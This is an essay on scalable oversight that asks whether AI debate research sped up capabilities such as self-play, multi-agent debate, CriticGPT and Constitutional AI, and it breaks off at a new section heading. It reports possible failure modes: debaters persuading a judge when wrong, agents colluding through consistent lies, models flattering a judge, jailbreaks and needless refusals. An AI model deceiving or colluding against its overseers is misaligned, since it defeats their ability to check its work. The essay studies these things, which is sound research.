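# Would frontier AI labs have developed debate-like methods without safety research?

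## What debate research is, and what it means to ask whether it mattered

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their human supervisors. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, and training rewards the one that persuades the judge. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in May 2018. It is part of scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on how to supervise systems on tasks their supervisors cannot judge unaided.

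Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, now use several methods that resemble debate. Their models criticise their own drafts, learn by competing against copies of themselves, or work in groups whose members check one another. The labs use these methods largely to make models more capable, which raises the question of whether safety researchers who worked on debate made those capabilities arrive sooner. If they did, that is a drawback of the research, to be weighed against whatever people learned from it about supervision. If the labs would have reached the same methods a few weeks later anyway, the drawback is close to zero, and the importance of the research depends on whether anyone else would have done the work on supervision.

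### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, began from a weakness in training AI on human preferences. A person can reward good behaviour only if she can recognise it, and some answers contain flaws too subtle for her to find. A second AI system could point the flaws out. But a claimed flaw may itself be bogus, in a way she also cannot see, and so may the rebuttal. Their proposal lets the objections run on until they reach something she can check. In its simplest form the game has five steps:

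1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said "the most useful true thing".
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

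The two agents can be copies of one network that improves by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did to learn chess and Go. Because human time is limited, a model trained to predict the human judge's verdicts can replace the judge in most debates.

The paper's example is a debate about where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Alice replies that Bali won't work because the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob counters that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. The debate shouldn't stop earlier, because the judge may still be missing a relevant fact. After Bob's first answer, she may think Bali is obviously right because she has forgotten about the passport, and after Alice's reply she may switch to Alaska because she has never heard of expedited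 service.

Each agent in this exchange makes the point that most damages the other's case, rather than listing the merits of Balinese beaches or Alaskan summers. If both are strong players, that single line of argument is evidence about the whole tree of arguments they could have had, much as an amateur can learn which opening was better from one game between Go masters. Under this strict rule, Alice should lose if she answers Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", because Bob has already beaten her original answer.

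Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. They hope that where the claim holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. If the claim is false in a given setting, training would reward agents for being persuasive even when they are wrong. Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind raised this worry within months in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They asked whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

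The theoretical case for debate is an analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. P contains the problems a computer can solve in time that grows polynomially with the size of the input, the usual standard for "feasible". NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, even if finding one is hard. Leike and colleagues give the example of a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, which may take exponential time to find but can be checked quickly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as playing Go perfectly with a turn limit.

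Suppose a fast program H replaces the human judge. If H answers a question q by itself, it can handle problems in P. If Alice proposes a solution x and H checks it, the pair can handle NP, since the question becomes whether there is an x that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x). If Bob can then reply, the question becomes whether Alice has an x that H accepts whatever reply y Bob makes, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE.

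Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob points out which one. They repeat this with the half he picks until only a single number is left. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. However, this setting assumes that the judge never errs and that the agents have unlimited computing power, and the paper describes the argument as only an analogy.

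Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue in words, so the experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a classifier that could see only a few pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. In the debate version, two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel each, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

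Those numbers are for games in which the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the game, accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The judge also had an easier choice than before, between two digits instead of ten, although the liar could try all nine possible lies and the honest player lost if any of them worked. Neither player was trained. A search program with full access to the judge chose the pixels by playing out thousands of continuations before each move. So honesty had the advantage when both sides played close to their best, in a game where the evidence could not be faked. It remained unclear whether training would produce such play, or whether any of this would carry over to language. Later experiments with language have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*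 (2026) reports better accuracy for human judges but no consistent gain for weaker models.

### A safety method that labs might want anyway

The 2018 paper contains a remark that bears directly on whether debate research fed into capabilities. A trained agent need only state its answer, because the debates are used to train it, but Irving and colleagues add in a parenthesis that agents could simulate debates at test time to strengthen their answers. Irving was more explicit the following March, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He said the system could play a thousand debates from the same question and learn from them more accurately what the answer might be, as a Go program plays out many games to find its best move. He also observed that a model that has learned to criticise itself can raise its performance by repeating the process.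 These remarks outline how to get better answers by spending extra computation on self-criticism, but he offered no results for the idea.

The other remark is that the authors wanted agents trained by debate to be about as strong as agents trained with no safety measures, so that safe approaches could compete with unsafe ones. Leike and colleagues set themselves the same condition, which they called "economical": a lab should not lose performance or money by choosing the safer method. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, conceded that debate might not meet this condition, since agents trained to debate use more computation than agents trained to answer directly.

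I would not read this ambition as evidence for one side only.

A lab will readily adopt a method that has no downside for it, so research on such a method is more likely to speed up its development. But the lab also has every reason to invent the method itself, which makes it less likely that the research made the difference. The researchers even found it plausible that a sufficiently capable model would try to counter its own arguments internally without being trained to, because adversarial reflection is a good way to think.

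### Two things called debate

In 2023, Du and colleagues used "debate" for a different method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of a model answer a question independently. Each then reads the others' answers and may keep or revise its own, and after a few rounds the most common answer becomes the final one. There is no judge and no winner. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes "debate for oversight" from this method, "debate for answer generation", which is usually called multi-agent debate.

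Debate for oversight succeeds if the judge ends up right, while multi-agent debate succeeds if the models' answer improves, and either can happen without the other. In the MNIST game, the players saw the whole digit from the start, so only the judge's answer improved. A group of models might also reach a better proof through discussion that no supervisor can follow. The rules differ too. An agent that drops its answer halfway through a debate for oversight loses, as Alice would if she dropped Hawaii, whereas multi-agent debate is meant to get agents to drop bad answers. Finally, the 2018 proposal is a way of training models, while Du and colleagues used existing models without further training.

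This distinction doesn't quite match the one between safety and capability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) draws the same distinction, then studies debate as a way of deciding which answers to reward in training. Debate beat one-sided advocacy in three of the paper's five pairings of models. A lab could want good oversight for commercial reasons alone, because a judge who labels answers more accurately provides a better training signal, which can produce a more capable model.

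### Earlier, or different

The counterfactual impact of research is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Most useful methods in a crowded field would have been developed eventually, so it is more informative to ask how much sooner the research led to them. If a lab released a system of cooperating models in March, but would have released it in June had nobody worked on debate, then debate research sped up the release by three months. How much that matters depends on how much the system adds to what the lab could already do.

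Research can also change the form a method takes. A lab that knew the oversight literature might have trained critics to help a person find mistakes, while a lab that had never heard of debate might have built critics just as early but trained them only to raise test scores. Someone who compared only the dates would conclude that the research had no impact.

The answer also depends on which work we imagine removing. Without the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues would have worked on something else, quite possibly amplification, Christiano's earlier scheme for answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. They found debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they expected the two to have similar capabilities in theory. Removing only that paper would therefore take away rather little. The comparison that matters here is the more demanding one, which removes all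 safety-motivated work on debate since 2018.

Nobody can observe a world without safety research on debate, so the best substitute is evidence of independent invention. If people reached a method at about the same time without taking it from one another, removing one of them would probably have delayed it only slightly.

### Five questions for each case

The evidence on any particular method is indirect, and it comes from five questions:

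1. Which work came first?
2. What source do the authors of the later work name?
3. Which people moved between the groups?
4. Is a frontier lab known to use the method?
5. How much does the method gain when its rivals may use the same amount of computation?

Publication dates can rule out influence. Debate could not have influenced AlphaGo, for example, because AlphaGo came two years earlier. But dates are poor evidence that influence occurred, since a five-year gap between two papers fits slow influence and no influence equally well. Publication also lags behind the work, so a gap of a few months between two groups' papers is very weak evidence of who had an idea first.

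What authors say about their sources is better evidence, though neither a citation nor its absence settles whether one work influenced another. Researchers often add related work after the method is finished, sometimes because a reviewer asked for it, and they may not cite an idea they picked up in conversation because they forget where they heard it. An account of how someone arrived at an idea is stronger evidence. The 2018 paper cites AlphaGo, along with chess, shogi and Dota 2, as grounds for optimism about self-play, and a reader could take that for ordinary background. Irving explained only in the interview with the Future of Life Institute that AlphaGo had made the proposal suddenly clear to him. He had been imagining a module to explain answers, then another to explain the explanations, which seemed ridiculous. Then he saw that if each module looked for flaws in the one before, the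 result was a zero-sum game, which machine learning was good at. Even this is one person's recollection, about a year after the event.

Shared staff and co-authors show that an idea could have passed between groups. Igor Mordatch, one of Du's co-authors in 2023, had also co-written three papers that Irving and colleagues cited in 2018, and the MNIST experiment follows one of them in training the judge beforehand. The two literatures were therefore close, but the citations only show that Irving and colleagues drew on Mordatch's work, and we can't tell from them whether he drew on theirs. If the two groups had no people in common, that would be weak evidence of independence, because everyone can read the same papers.

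Whether a frontier lab uses a method matters because a method that stays in academic papers has done little to speed up frontier AI development. A lab's announcement can show that it uses a method, but seldom shows where its engineers got the idea or how much the product's performance depends on it. A lab's silence is even weaker evidence, because labs have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret.

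Comparing debate with simpler methods at equal compute puts a rough upper limit on how much its early development could have mattered. If a simpler method does as well with the same compute, then developing debate a year earlier accelerated very little. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) points out that early papers on multi-agent debate did not make this comparison. The natural method to compare against is majority voting, in which one model answers many times and the most common answer is chosen. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. A single attempt scored 64.3%, voting 68.7% and debate 70.0%. Debate therefore gained 5.7 points over a single attempt but only 1.3 points, or thirteen questions, over voting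 with comparable compute, which is about the size of the sampling error on either score.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) found no advantage for debate. Across 23 mostly small open models, debate averaged 84.4% and voting 84.8% with the same number of generated answers. This comparison favored debate because it ignored how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each method processed. Debate processed 3.4 times as many because its agents repeatedly read one another's answers. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the set-up may also explain part of their disagreement. The best debates in the test by Wunderlich and colleagues had four agents and two rounds, whereas Ferreira and colleagues ran three agents for three rounds and found that nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange.

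Both comparisons concern answers from models that had already finished training. A lab could still get more out of debate by using it to generate training data or rewards, and an equal-compute test of finished models would not measure that benefit.

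## Self-play, from board games to language models

Training models by debate requires two skilled debaters, which the 2018 proposal produces through self-play. By then researchers had been developing self-play on board games for almost sixty years, for reasons unrelated to supervising AI. Safety research therefore first borrowed from game-playing research. It is harder to establish whether safety research later influenced work on self-play, since a method for winning at Go doesn't include a way to score an argument.

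### Checkers and backgammon

Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn, in eight to ten hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who programmed it. His program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position as a weighted sum of features, such as which side had more pieces. It learned the weights partly by playing itself.

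Samuel had little success when one program tried to learn from both sides of the board at once, so he split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. At the end, "a neutral portion of the program" determined which player was ahead. If Alpha was ahead, Beta received Alpha's scoring system. If Beta was ahead, Alpha got a black mark. After three black marks, the program drastically changed Alpha's weights, assuming Alpha was on the wrong track.

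Samuel also noticed that a program of this kind gets better at whatever its score rewards. He had fixed the rule that having more pieces is good. If that rule were reversed, he wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers and get better at it with practice. He thought a suitable task should have a definite goal and known rules, but conceded that many economically important problems lack such rules.

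The next landmark came more than thirty years later. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) described a neural network that taught itself backgammon, and named Samuel's program as a forerunner. The network estimated how the game would end from each position and chose the move with the best estimate for whichever side was to play. After each move, the learning rule shifted earlier estimates towards the newest one, and at the end of the game, towards the actual result. The network began with random weights, so it played badly at first. Some early games lasted thousands of moves, compared with the usual 50 or 60 between people.

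Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned from recorded expert games and used features he had designed by hand. After 200,000 games against itself, a network given only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon. Once he added the hand-designed features, TD-Gammon surpassed every previous backgammon program. Version 2.1 lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games, and Robertie thought the program had found a few strategies better than those of the best human players.

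That comparison matters for debate because oversight is hardest on tasks where no human expert can supply good examples. TD-Gammon is early evidence that self-play can work without such examples, at least when the rules determine who won.

### How AlphaZero learns

*Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that Go was too subtle for anyone to write down good rules of thumb, so programs had to learn the game. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned at first from databases of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero (October 2017), learned from self-play alone. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained that this was attractive because human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. The program started with no knowledge of strategy and within three days found strategies that human players had never discovered, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns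 to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017).

About two months later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They called the general version AlphaZero. Its training loop works like this:

1. A neural network starts with random parameters θ. Given a board position, it produces a probability for each possible move, written **p**, and an estimate v of how the game will end.
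2. Before each move, the program plays out many simulated continuations. It favours moves that it has tried rarely, that the network rates as likely, and that have led to good positions. This search produces a new set of move probabilities, **π**.
3. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game is over. The rules then give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
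4. Training adjusts θ so that v moves closer to z and **p** moves closer to **π**.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

In step 4, training minimises

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search, and the third discourages large parameters. The loop works because the network plays better with search than without it. The network learns to imitate this stronger play, which makes the next search stronger.

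AlphaGo Zero used a contest like Samuel's between Alpha and Beta. The best version so far generated all the training games, and a new version replaced it only if it won more than 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero had no such contest and continually updated a single network.

Very little of this depends on the particular game. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game but used nearly identical settings. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it lost none of 100 games to Stockfish and eight of 100 to Elmo, the champion shogi program.

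The method depends on a huge number of games, each with a clear result. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and only 64 to train the networks. A person could not have scored games at that rate, but nobody had to, because the rules determined each result.

### What the debate proposal took from games

The debate paper followed five months after AlphaZero and draws heavily on it. Suppose AlphaZero recommends a move in Go. A novice can't tell whether the move is good, but she can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then ask for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends. Then she only has to see who has the higher score. Irving and colleagues therefore describe AlphaZero as their debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge, and they treat its success as a reason to be confident that debate could reach superhuman performance.

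They also list two benefits that debate gets from self-play. The first is a natural curriculum. If both debaters begin at random, each has to beat only a random opponent at first, and the task gets harder as the other side improves. The second is existing research, which included the board games, Dota 2 (a video game for which OpenAI had trained a system by self-play), and generative adversarial networks (a method from 2014 that trains image generators through competition). They write that debate lets progress in these areas "carry over to AI alignment".

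Several details of the debate work also came from Go. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the search program chose which pixels to explore using a rule from AlphaGo Zero, without the trained network. If the speaking order turned out to favor one side, the judge could add points to the other side's score, as Go does by giving the second player 6.5 points.

Game-playing research also shaped how Irving and colleagues thought about one way training might fail. Two debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. A possible remedy is to train against a pool of earlier opponents, as the first AlphaGo did, though later versions succeeded without one. Irving and colleagues had no theory of when self-play converges, but they expected debate to benefit from whatever game researchers discovered.

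The dates, the citations, the borrowed search rule and Irving's later account of how AlphaGo prompted the idea all indicate that self-play in games influenced debate, not the other way around. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and the 2017 Dota 2 system would have arrived when they did even if nobody had ever worked on debate.

### From a score to an argument

Labs already had self-play, but its history in games is a reason to be careful about assuming that they would have applied it to arguments in natural language just as early without the debate paper.

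How soon people can apply an old idea to a new problem depends mostly on which other parts they still need. Self-play succeeded in chess within about two months of succeeding in Go because almost nothing else was needed. Backgammon took more than thirty years after checkers, although self-play was available throughout. Dice give a backgammon player several hundred possible continuations at each turn, which rules out the deep searches that work in checkers. Tesauro credits two later developments with making progress possible: neural networks and similar methods that can learn complicated scoring functions, and learning rules that compare successive predictions.

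Self-play with arguments in natural language needed at least two things, one of which was a model that could argue. Language models in 2018 could not, so no lab could have trained good debaters that year, however well it knew the proposal. Any head start that "AI Safety via Debate" provided was useless until language models improved, and in the meantime every lab could also read about AlphaZero's self-play. The acceleration to worry about is thus much shorter than the time since 2018. It is the time between when models could argue well enough and when someone who had never heard of the debate proposal would have tried making them compete at it.

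That interval could still be more than zero, because the judge was also missing. The rules of Go determine who won, but no rules do that for an argument about where to go on vacation, so someone has to judge it. The model that stands in for debate's human judge came from a 2017 paper by Christiano and others on learning from human preferences, so it would still exist in a world that lacked only debate research. The debate paper added the choice of game, a zero-sum exchange with rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy. A researcher who knew only AlphaZero would have to work out those rules herself. She might well let two models compete for a judge's approval and give up when she found that they had become good at flattering the judge, a failure like Samuel's give-away checkers.

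A lab that mainly wanted more capable models also had an easier option than debate, which was to train on tasks that a computer can score. Irving and colleagues warned that debate might struggle to compete with self-play in simulated environments, which may be only weakly related to human goals but can produce training examples much faster than people can answer questions. In programming and mathematics, a computer can similarly run a program against tests or check a formal proof. A lab that already admired AlphaZero would probably start with these tasks, since they need no judge.

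Without debate research, I think labs would most likely still have applied self-play to checkable problems at about the same time as they actually did. They might have come to open-ended argument later, or not at all. Capabilities would hardly have been delayed, since the work on checkable problems never depended on the debate proposal. But researchers might not have tried to design games that still work when the judge makes mistakes.

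### A cooperative game at Meta

One paper from a major lab, *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), does credit the debate proposal. The work came mostly from Meta, with co-authors at Johns Hopkins University. It addresses two opposite ways a model can fail. Clever prompts can trick the model into giving harmful answers, and it may also refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to steal someone's heart.

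Their method, WaltzRL, trains two agents together. A conversation agent drafts an answer, and a feedback agent labels the draft as unsafe, an unnecessary refusal, or neither. If the feedback agent finds a fault, it sends advice and the conversation agent writes a second draft. Both agents start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta.

A separate language model takes the place of the rules of Go. It judges each draft, and the conversation agent earns 1 if the draft is neither unsafe nor an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The main reward for the feedback agent is the improvement it brings about:

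reward for feedback = score of the revised answer − score of the first answer

The feedback agent earns this reward only if it also labelled the first draft correctly. If its advice turns a good answer into a bad one, it loses a point.

Zhang and colleagues compared WaltzRL with several simpler arrangements. The figures below are averages over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless prompts. Lower is better in both columns.

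| Method | Attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| One model trained with the same reward | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Two agents, no training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Feedback agent trained, conversation agent fixed | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Most of the improvement on harmless prompts comes from ordinary training, since one model trained alone gets within a point of WaltzRL. The second agent makes more difference against attacks, where it cuts the success rate by more than two thirds. But the comparison doesn't hold compute equal, because the single model answers once while WaltzRL can produce a draft, advice and a revision. Some of the gap may come from the second attempt, and Zhang and colleagues did not test a trained single model that could revise its own drafts.

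Another of their tests suggests that the content of the criticism matters too. They gave the untrained conversation agent stock feedback based on the correct labels, telling it to avoid unsafe content or to stop refusing. It still refused 16.6% of harmless prompts, so specific reasons seem to be better at changing its answer than a stock instruction to stop refusing.

In their discussion of related work, Zhang and colleagues credit Irving and colleagues with initiating the literature on safety via debate, and they contrast debate's zero-sum competition with their own game, in which both agents pursue the same goal. Their introduction, which doesn't mention debate, starts from the faults of safeguard models, separate filters that block a whole response if any part of it looks dangerous. They discuss self-play under a different heading from debate, which covers a method by Liu and others in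 which one model plays both attacker and defender, and work that trains a model to both produce and verify answers to improve its reasoning.

This shows that they knew of the debate proposal and found it a useful contrast, but not that they got their method from it. Somebody might think of making debaters cooperate after reading about competing ones, or because they were tired of crude filters and wanted one that explained its decisions.

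Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honesty but rejected this because nobody can define honesty in advance, so the two agents could collude by telling lies that fit together. In WaltzRL, both agents gain when the same judge approves of the final answer, so neither has a reason to point out the judge's mistakes. That may do little harm if the judge is good at recognising dangerous answers and needless refusals. But on questions the judge can't assess, this shared reward would remove the protection that competition was meant to provide in debate.

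Even if WaltzRL descended directly from debate research, it would be a weak example of debate speeding up capabilities. Training changed the conversation agent's score from 34.8% to 33.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 68.0% to 68.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues counted this as a success because they had hoped to make the model safer without making it worse at anything else. They describe WaltzRL as developed strictly for research and tested it on a model far smaller than those at the frontier.

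## Models that criticise their own answers

Debate research is more likely to have sped up the development of self-critique than of self-play, because safety researchers were early to work on self-critique. In June 2022 a team at OpenAI presented models trained to point out flaws in written answers, and named debate among the ideas behind the work. Over the next nine months, researchers elsewhere published several methods in which a model revises its own output. Some of this later work had other origins, however, and recent reasoning models can learn to check their own work from training that involves no critiques, so the timing alone doesn't show that the labs learned self-critique from safety research.

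### Critiques as help for human judges

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worked on the same problem as debate. They trained a model to point out flaws that people might miss when rating answers, and they trace the idea to amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling. Leike and others proposed the last of these in 2018, as a method in which people train assistants to help them evaluate harder work. Leike is also a co-author of the 2022 paper, and Saunders had earlier worked with Christiano on debate experiments.

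The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In one example, the summary gave the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revised summary named the game, Minecraft. Contractors wrote thousands of such examples, which the model learned to imitate. The same model learned to write summaries, decide whether a summary had a flaw, describe the flaw, judge whether a critique was helpful, and rewrite the summary, so the critic was no more capable than the writer it criticised.

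In the central experiment, people listed as many flaws in a summary as they could, and half of them also saw up to eight critiques from the model. Those who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. When the model had written the summaries, they found flaws in 78% of them, compared with 54% for people without critiques, and rated them 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6.

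These figures alone don't show that the critiques were right, because someone who sees eight complaints may accept bad ones. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked some contractors to write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without, each with a standard error of about five points. The contractors who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the criticisms written with help to be valid, and 73% of those written without it. The extra criticisms were therefore mostly as sound as the others, although the largest increase was in minor flaws.

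However, these summaries were not very hard to judge, taking a person about ten minutes at most. The experiment shows that critiques make careless judges more careful, but debate is meant to help with answers that a careful judge would still get wrong.

### Spotting a flaw and stating it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues proposed a way to measure this, using three quantities:

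- G is the average quality of one answer from the model.
- D is the average quality when the model writes two answers and its own flaw detector picks the better one.
- C is the average quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, and the choice goes to the answer whose critique a person finds less serious.

The difference D − C then estimates how much the model can detect but cannot put into words. It was positive for summaries and did not shrink as models got larger. It was also positive for a type of logic puzzle, but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for reading-comprehension questions. The difference can be negative because a person, or a program that knows the right answer, checks each critique, which gives C an advantage over D.

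A positive gap could appear even if the model is not withholding specific flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the detector might associate a particular contractor's writing style with mistakes. It would then correctly flag that contractor's summary as flawed without having found anything wrong with it.

This gap matters much more for oversight than for capabilities. A supervisor can check a flaw only if somebody tells her what it is, so she needs C to be high. A lab that only wants better answers needs only D to be high, because the detector can choose among answers without explaining its choice. Labs have trained separate verifiers to do this.

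The paper's tests of self-improvement fit that view. Only large models could use their critiques to write better summaries. Even then, at roughly equal compute, this worked only about as well as writing eight summaries and using the detector to pick the best. Writing eight revisions without a critique, and picking among them the same way, seemed to work better than either. A lab that read the paper for ways to improve its models would have found little reason to train them to write critiques.

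Saunders and colleagues also tested a two-step version of debate. One model gives an answer, a second gives a critique, and the answer counts as good only if the critique is unhelpful. This is the ∃x ∀y pattern from the 2018 proposal, where the goal is to find an answer that survives every critique. They measured how often an honest summary would beat a misleading one if the model's own ratings of the critiques decided the winner. Sampling more critiques and keeping the best helped, but accuracy levelled off below that of the plain flaw detector, so this first test of debate with these critics failed. They caution that the ratings may have favoured nitpicks over serious flaws, and they expect debate to help more on tasks where people's direct judgements are systematically wrong.

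### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. They also worked at OpenAI, and they describe Saunders and colleagues as their closest predecessor. Their critic, CriticGPT, belongs to the GPT-4 family. It reads a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer, and comments on what is wrong with each. They trained it in five steps:

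1. Contractors take code that ChatGPT wrote and insert subtle bugs, with a note describing each one. They try to choose bugs that an existing critic misses in at least one of three attempts.
2. The model writes several critiques of the altered code.
3. The same contractors, who know where the bug is, rate the critiques.
4. A reward model learns to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score well with the reward model.
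5. In use, a search produces 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of *r* + λ*n*, where *r* is the reward model's score and *n* is the number of passages the critique quotes.

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms.

The planted bugs are the important part of this design. Someone rating a critique of unfamiliar code may not know whether an obscure complaint is right or whether the critique missed a worse bug. If she planted a bug herself, she can at least tell whether the critic found it. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without planted bugs, and these did much worse in automated tests.

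The human reviewers in the comparison were contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about fifty minutes per review. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, and preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote better reviews than contractors working alone in 60% of comparisons, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

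Some of this success would have come without any research on critics. Ordinary ChatGPT, when simply prompted for a critique, also caught more planted bugs than the contractors. On natural errors, raters preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT in 63% of comparisons, a moderate gain. On planted bugs, McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without the special training would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT. They call this a naive extrapolation, and CriticGPT trained mostly on planted bugs, so the figure probably overstates its advantage on ordinary code.

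They then ran the critic over ChatGPT training data that a contractor had already rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison may slightly favour the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Even so, a lab would want a tool that finds mistakes in data it had already paid people to check.

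Critiques did not significantly help on a harder test, in which contractors saw one right and one wrong solution to a difficult programming problem and had twenty minutes to pick the right one without running the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because the model had taken many attempts to find a correct solution, while the critic had only one attempt to find the bug in a wrong one. Oversight researchers worry about the same problem on a larger scale, where the system that produces the work has more resources than the system that checks it.

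CriticGPT is the most plausible case in which oversight research on critiques also improved capabilities. McAleese and colleagues distinguish scalable oversight from self-correction, which uses extra computation to improve the model's answer. But better judgements also make better training data. The researchers expect that if contractors catch more bugs, models trained on their ratings will write better code, and they list less buggy code as one of their reasons for studying programming. They did not test this expectation because that would have required training models with and without the critic's help, which was too expensive. They also note that the critic might introduce consistent errors into the ratings, which could make the trained model worse.

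OpenAI would probably have built something like CriticGPT without safety research. Machine-learning researchers had worked on automated code review since at least 2018 to improve code that people write, and McAleese and colleagues cite two examples. If a company pays experienced programmers for fifty minutes of review and learns that a prompted chatbot catches more bugs, it can see the opportunity without a theory of debate. But OpenAI might well have left out the parts that matter most for oversight, such as counting the bugs the critic made up and testing whether a person and a critic do better together.

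### Critique and revision at Anthropic

Anthropic used self-critique to make its assistant less harmful. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) start with a model trained only to be helpful and give it a prompt written to provoke a harmful answer. In their example, the user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. They then tell the model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, and it writes that hacking a neighbour's wifi is an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. When told to rewrite its answer, the model advises against the plan. The instructions for each round come from one of 16 principles, chosen at random. After four rounds for each of about 183,000 prompts, Bai and colleagues train a new model on the revised answers.

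The paper by Bai and colleagues was closely connected to oversight research. It cites Saunders and colleagues, and one of its stated aims is to use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. Amodei, one of its co-authors, was also one of the three people who wrote the debate proposal.

But Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary, by telling the model to rewrite its answer without criticising it first. The critiques helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones, and those written by the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were often inaccurate or exaggerated. Bai and colleagues kept the step because written critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent. So although critique research may well have shaped this method, the critiques contributed little to the result in the models that mattered commercially. The revisions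 also scored progressively worse on helpfulness alone, so the step did not make the model better at its work, whatever Anthropic gained in harmlessness.

### Revision without oversight research

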